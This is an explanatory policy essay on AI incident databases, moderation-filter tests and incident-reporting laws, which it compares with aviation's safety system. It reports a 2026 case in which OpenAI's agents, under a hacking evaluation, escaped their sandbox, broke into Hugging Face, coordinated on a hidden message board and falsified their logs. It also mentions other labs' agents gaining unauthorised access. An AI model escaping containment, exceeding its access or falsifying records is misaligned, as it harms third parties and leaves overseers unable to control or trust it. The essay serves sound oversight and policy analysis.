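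Some harms warrant a ban. In response to "nudify" apps, the July 2026 regulation prohibits the sale and use of AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. They also cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The regulation therefore addresses the deepfakes in Hoffmann's sample that could have come from either kind of tool. A general generator's precautions are adequate if they match current good practice and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, so regulators will still have to decide how to measure that likelihood and how low it must be.

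## Do catalogues and reporting duties prevent repeat failures?

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID), arguing that companies repeat one another's mistakes because the field has no shared record of them. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) uses commercial aviation as its model. Deaths per passenger mile there had fallen 81-fold since 1970, which McGregor attributed partly to the industry investigating its accidents and keeping the findings in a shared database.

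The paper gives two hypothetical examples of how this might work for AI. A product manager planning a recommendation system for children finds Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos, and adds requirements to prevent a repeat. A risk officer whose social network is about to launch automatic translation finds an incident in which police arrested a user after software translated "good morning" as "attack them". McGregor accepted that no technical fix could rule out such mistranslations at the time, but the company could at least label the text as machine-translated. A public record also makes it harder for a company to claim that it couldn't have known about a risk.

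A catalogue only makes old failures easier to look up. To prevent a repeat, somebody has to look up the relevant failure and respond with an effective change to the new product.

### What aviation has besides a database

In the United States, an airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident and of certain serious incidents. The NTSB investigates, and it is independent of both the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses to NASA, which removes their names. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The FAA can also order every airline that flies a type of aircraft to repair it or stop flying it.

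AI has very little mandatory investigation of failures or enforcement of fixes. Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) work mostly from news stories and can't demand a company's logs or make anyone change a product.

The Boeing 737 MAX, Incident 3 in the AIID, shows how much the power to order changes can matter. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading led the flight-control software on a Lion Air plane to push its nose down repeatedly until it crashed. Within two weeks the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. Investigators recorded and publicised the failure, but in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed after another faulty reading triggered the same software. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet, and the FAA kept it grounded until November 2020, by which time Boeing had changed the software.

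The 81-fold improvement also reflects better engines, navigation and training, so record-keeping alone can't explain it. Lessons transfer more easily in aviation than in AI because, as McGregor noted, aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI for almost anything. A fault in one 737 MAX probably exists in all of them, but a carmaker may learn nothing from a chatbot's mistake.

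Other industries offer models too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, including whether reports go to a regulator or another agency. Pilots, for example, may well tell NASA things they would hide from the agency that can suspend their licences.

### Replaying old failures

A catalogue can also be used to test safeguards. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether existing safeguards would have caught past chatbot failures. They work at Giskard, a company that sells tests for language models. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AIID and other sources and found 68 in which enough of the conversation was public. For each, they wrote a version in which the chatbot behaved properly.

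They then ran both versions through ten moderation systems, which screen messages for harmful content, and through three general-purpose language models acting as moderators. A good system would flag the original conversation and leave the corrected one alone. These are seven of the results:

| System | Original failures flagged, out of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
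| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with tailored instructions | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, with tailored instructions | 61 | 5 |

LLM Guard caught most of the failures but also flagged 51% of the harmless conversations. The paper reports a 40% false positive rate because it divides the 35 false alarms by all 87 alarms instead of by the 68 harmless conversations.

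Filters missed many of the incidents because more than a third involved false information, and most filters look for abuse. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, invented a refund policy, and a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on it. The answer was polite, and a filter can't tell that a policy is false without seeing the real one.

The general-purpose models did much better, but they had the advantage of instructions listing categories of failure that the researchers had drawn up from these same incidents. Even their low rate of false alarms could be a burden in practice. If one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, then in 100,000 conversations Claude 3.7 Sonnet would catch about 88 of the 100 failures and raise about 4,400 false alarms, so only 2% of its alarms would be real. It would probably do better with ordinary customers, because the corrected conversations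 still contain users' provocative questions. Newer models may also do better.

Le Jeune and colleagues also found that 69% of the incidents led to no change in how the chatbot operated, while 19% led to a patch and 12% to a shutdown. Those figures come from public sources, so a company that fixed its chatbot quietly would count as having made no change.

Catalogues can also show what a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry of agent incidents with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker plants instructions for an agent to find. The registry has 92 records of failures that involved no attacker. InjecAgent was designed to test only attacks, so a developer who used nothing else would not learn whether an agent might delete a database unprompted.

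### What companies do afterwards

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* examines how companies, courts and regulators respond to incidents. The researchers used a language model to list every response mentioned in one news article for each of 9,705 catalogue entries. The model found none in 29% of the articles. The researchers then sorted the responses in 6,893 entries, starting from an MIT list of ways to reduce AI risks. That list lacked separate categories for some common reactions, such as withdrawing a feature, suing, fining or paying compensation, so they added categories for these and for denial. At least 77% of the classified entries in each catalogue included a response from one of the added categories.

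Denials made up only 288 of about 24,000 labels. This doesn't show that companies usually accept blame, because an article may not mention that a company ignored the reporter's questions.

The study's main weakness as evidence about repeat failures is that it generally used the first article linked to each incident, so a repair made six months later wouldn't appear. The researchers state that they didn't check whether anyone carried out the reported actions or whether those actions prevented a recurrence. In one of their examples, the model extracted from an AIID article an apology from YouTube, the removal of more than 50 channels and stricter enforcement of its rules, though the article's headline was "YouTube Kids app is STILL showing disturbing videos".

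No published study appears to have shown that a catalogue reduced repeat failures. Kumar and colleagues rule out using their registry to estimate failure rates or judge whether safeguards work.

The invented court cases are the most discouraging example. In 2023 a US federal court fined two lawyers and their firm for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the story was reported worldwide. Still, the specialised database of similar filings grew almost fifteenfold in the year to April 2026. Many of these lawyers must have heard the warnings, but the tools kept making things up, and checking every citation takes time. One study cited in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* found such errors in more than 17% of answers from specialist legal products. Wrongful arrests after false face matches have also continued despite heavy publicity.

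These repeats don't prove that warnings are useless, because far more lawyers now use AI and there might have been even more repeats without the warnings. A proper test would compare repeats per use at companies that consult a catalogue with those at similar companies that don't. In a smaller, easier experiment, a large company could give half of its product teams the relevant incident records before they design a system, then count how many known failures each team's design guards against. That would at least show whether the teams act on the records.

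### Three laws and what they would catch

Legislators have begun to make companies report some failures. Sidhu and colleagues compare the triggers and deadlines in three laws:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most powerful models | Developers of the most powerful models |
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from interference with a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some kinds of deception by a model | The same events as in California |
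| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Start | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The Californian law imposed a duty to report in 2026, but Article 73 did not. Article 73 depends on the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems, so companies are unlikely to file reports under it before those rules apply. Article 55, however, already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

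California's SB 53 sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model's deception counts only if it undermines the developer's controls and materially increases such a risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, and the law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that New York's bill originally had a wider trigger, which included some events before any harm occurred. The state later adopted California's definition.

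The laws would treat attacks, noise and bias very differently:

| Invented failure | Article 73 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: someone tampers with AI that controls a power grid and permanently disables part of it | Report within 2 days | Report only if it involves a frontier model and meets the threshold |
| Noise: software that ranks emergency calls mishears a caller on a bad line, and the caller dies | Report within 10 days | Almost certainly no report |
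| Bias: a recruitment program marks down women's CVs, in breach of equality law | Report within 15 days | No report |
| Near miss: a member of staff corrects the emergency software in time | No report | No report |

The EU's rule on bias will uncover fewer cases than the table suggests, because a developer that never compares its program's decisions across many applicants may find no bias to report.

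### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Days later OpenAI announced that the attacker was a group of its own models. According to OpenAI's account, as described in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had been testing how well the models could hack in a closed environment, with some safety filters turned off. The models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face because the answers to the test might be there.

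The public therefore learned of the break-in from the victim and then from the developer. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a state emergency official told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Even if the law had required a report, it would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

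The law exempts evaluations only in its clause on deception, and only those "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than KQED's account, which says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and an outside investigation found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. A regulator could have argued that the deception clause applied, but would also have needed to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk.

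OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy research organisation, points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another.

OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They reported that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. But OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At its request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, which are among the first things an air accident investigator would want to know.

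OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails it uses in its products would have identified the break-in as unsafe. If that is right, the company already had a suitable safeguard but wasn't using it in the test. The report also sets out plans for tighter network security and closer monitoring, but SB 53 doesn't require an outside auditor to check that OpenAI follows them.

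Soon afterwards, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover any of these cases either. The German case came before the break-in at Hugging Face. If a law had required OpenAI to report and investigate it, the company might have tightened its controls in time to prevent the break-in.

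California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The governor signed a law that creates a framework for independent safety assessments (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI itself wants a stronger SB 53.

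### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, and most of them address something that went wrong in the Hugging Face case:

| Recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | A lack of deaths or injuries would not have removed the duty to report |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The law would clearly have covered an internal test |
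| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI could not have put its own safeguards off limits |
| Require more reliable ways to trace agents to whoever runs them | Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents had broken in |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators would have had better evidence to compare with the falsified logs |
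| Try out legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI would have had less reason to keep the May incident quiet |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Someone outside OpenAI would have verified its repairs and told its competitors what to look for |

Together these would give AI developers much of what airlines already have. The last recommendation is probably the most important for preventing repeats, because the others mainly produce better information. But it is weaker than the FAA's power to ground an aircraft, because it doesn't include stopping a company from using a model until the problem is fixed.

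### Objections to wider reporting

A wider reporting duty could send a regulator more trivial reports than it can handle. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Sidhu and colleagues note that developers' automatic monitors already raise more alarms than staff can easily check, and near misses would add to them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats sorting incident information by urgency as one of the state's main choices. A short standard form for near misses, with full investigations of only a few, would keep the work manageable.

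Investigations and data storage also cost money. The companies that SB 53 covers can afford both, so this is a weak objection in their case, but it would be stronger if legislators extended the same duties to every small business that uses an agent. Preserved logs may also contain users' private conversations, so a rule on keeping data needs to limit who can read it and for how long.

Companies also fear that their reports will become evidence against them, and the attorney general's lawsuit won't ease that fear. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a "safe harbor", a rule that protects companies from liability arising from their reports. If the protection is too broad, a victim like Hugging Face could lose the chance of compensation. Aviation's safe harbor is fairly narrow. It spares pilots a penalty for honest mistakes, but it doesn't cover crimes or accidents or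 stop passengers from suing the airline.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a detailed account of how agents escaped from a test could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the arrangement. Regulators could instead publish the lessons without the company's name, much as NASA does for pilots. But readers would often guess which company was responsible, because only a handful train the most powerful models, whereas any one of NASA's reports could have come from thousands of pilots.
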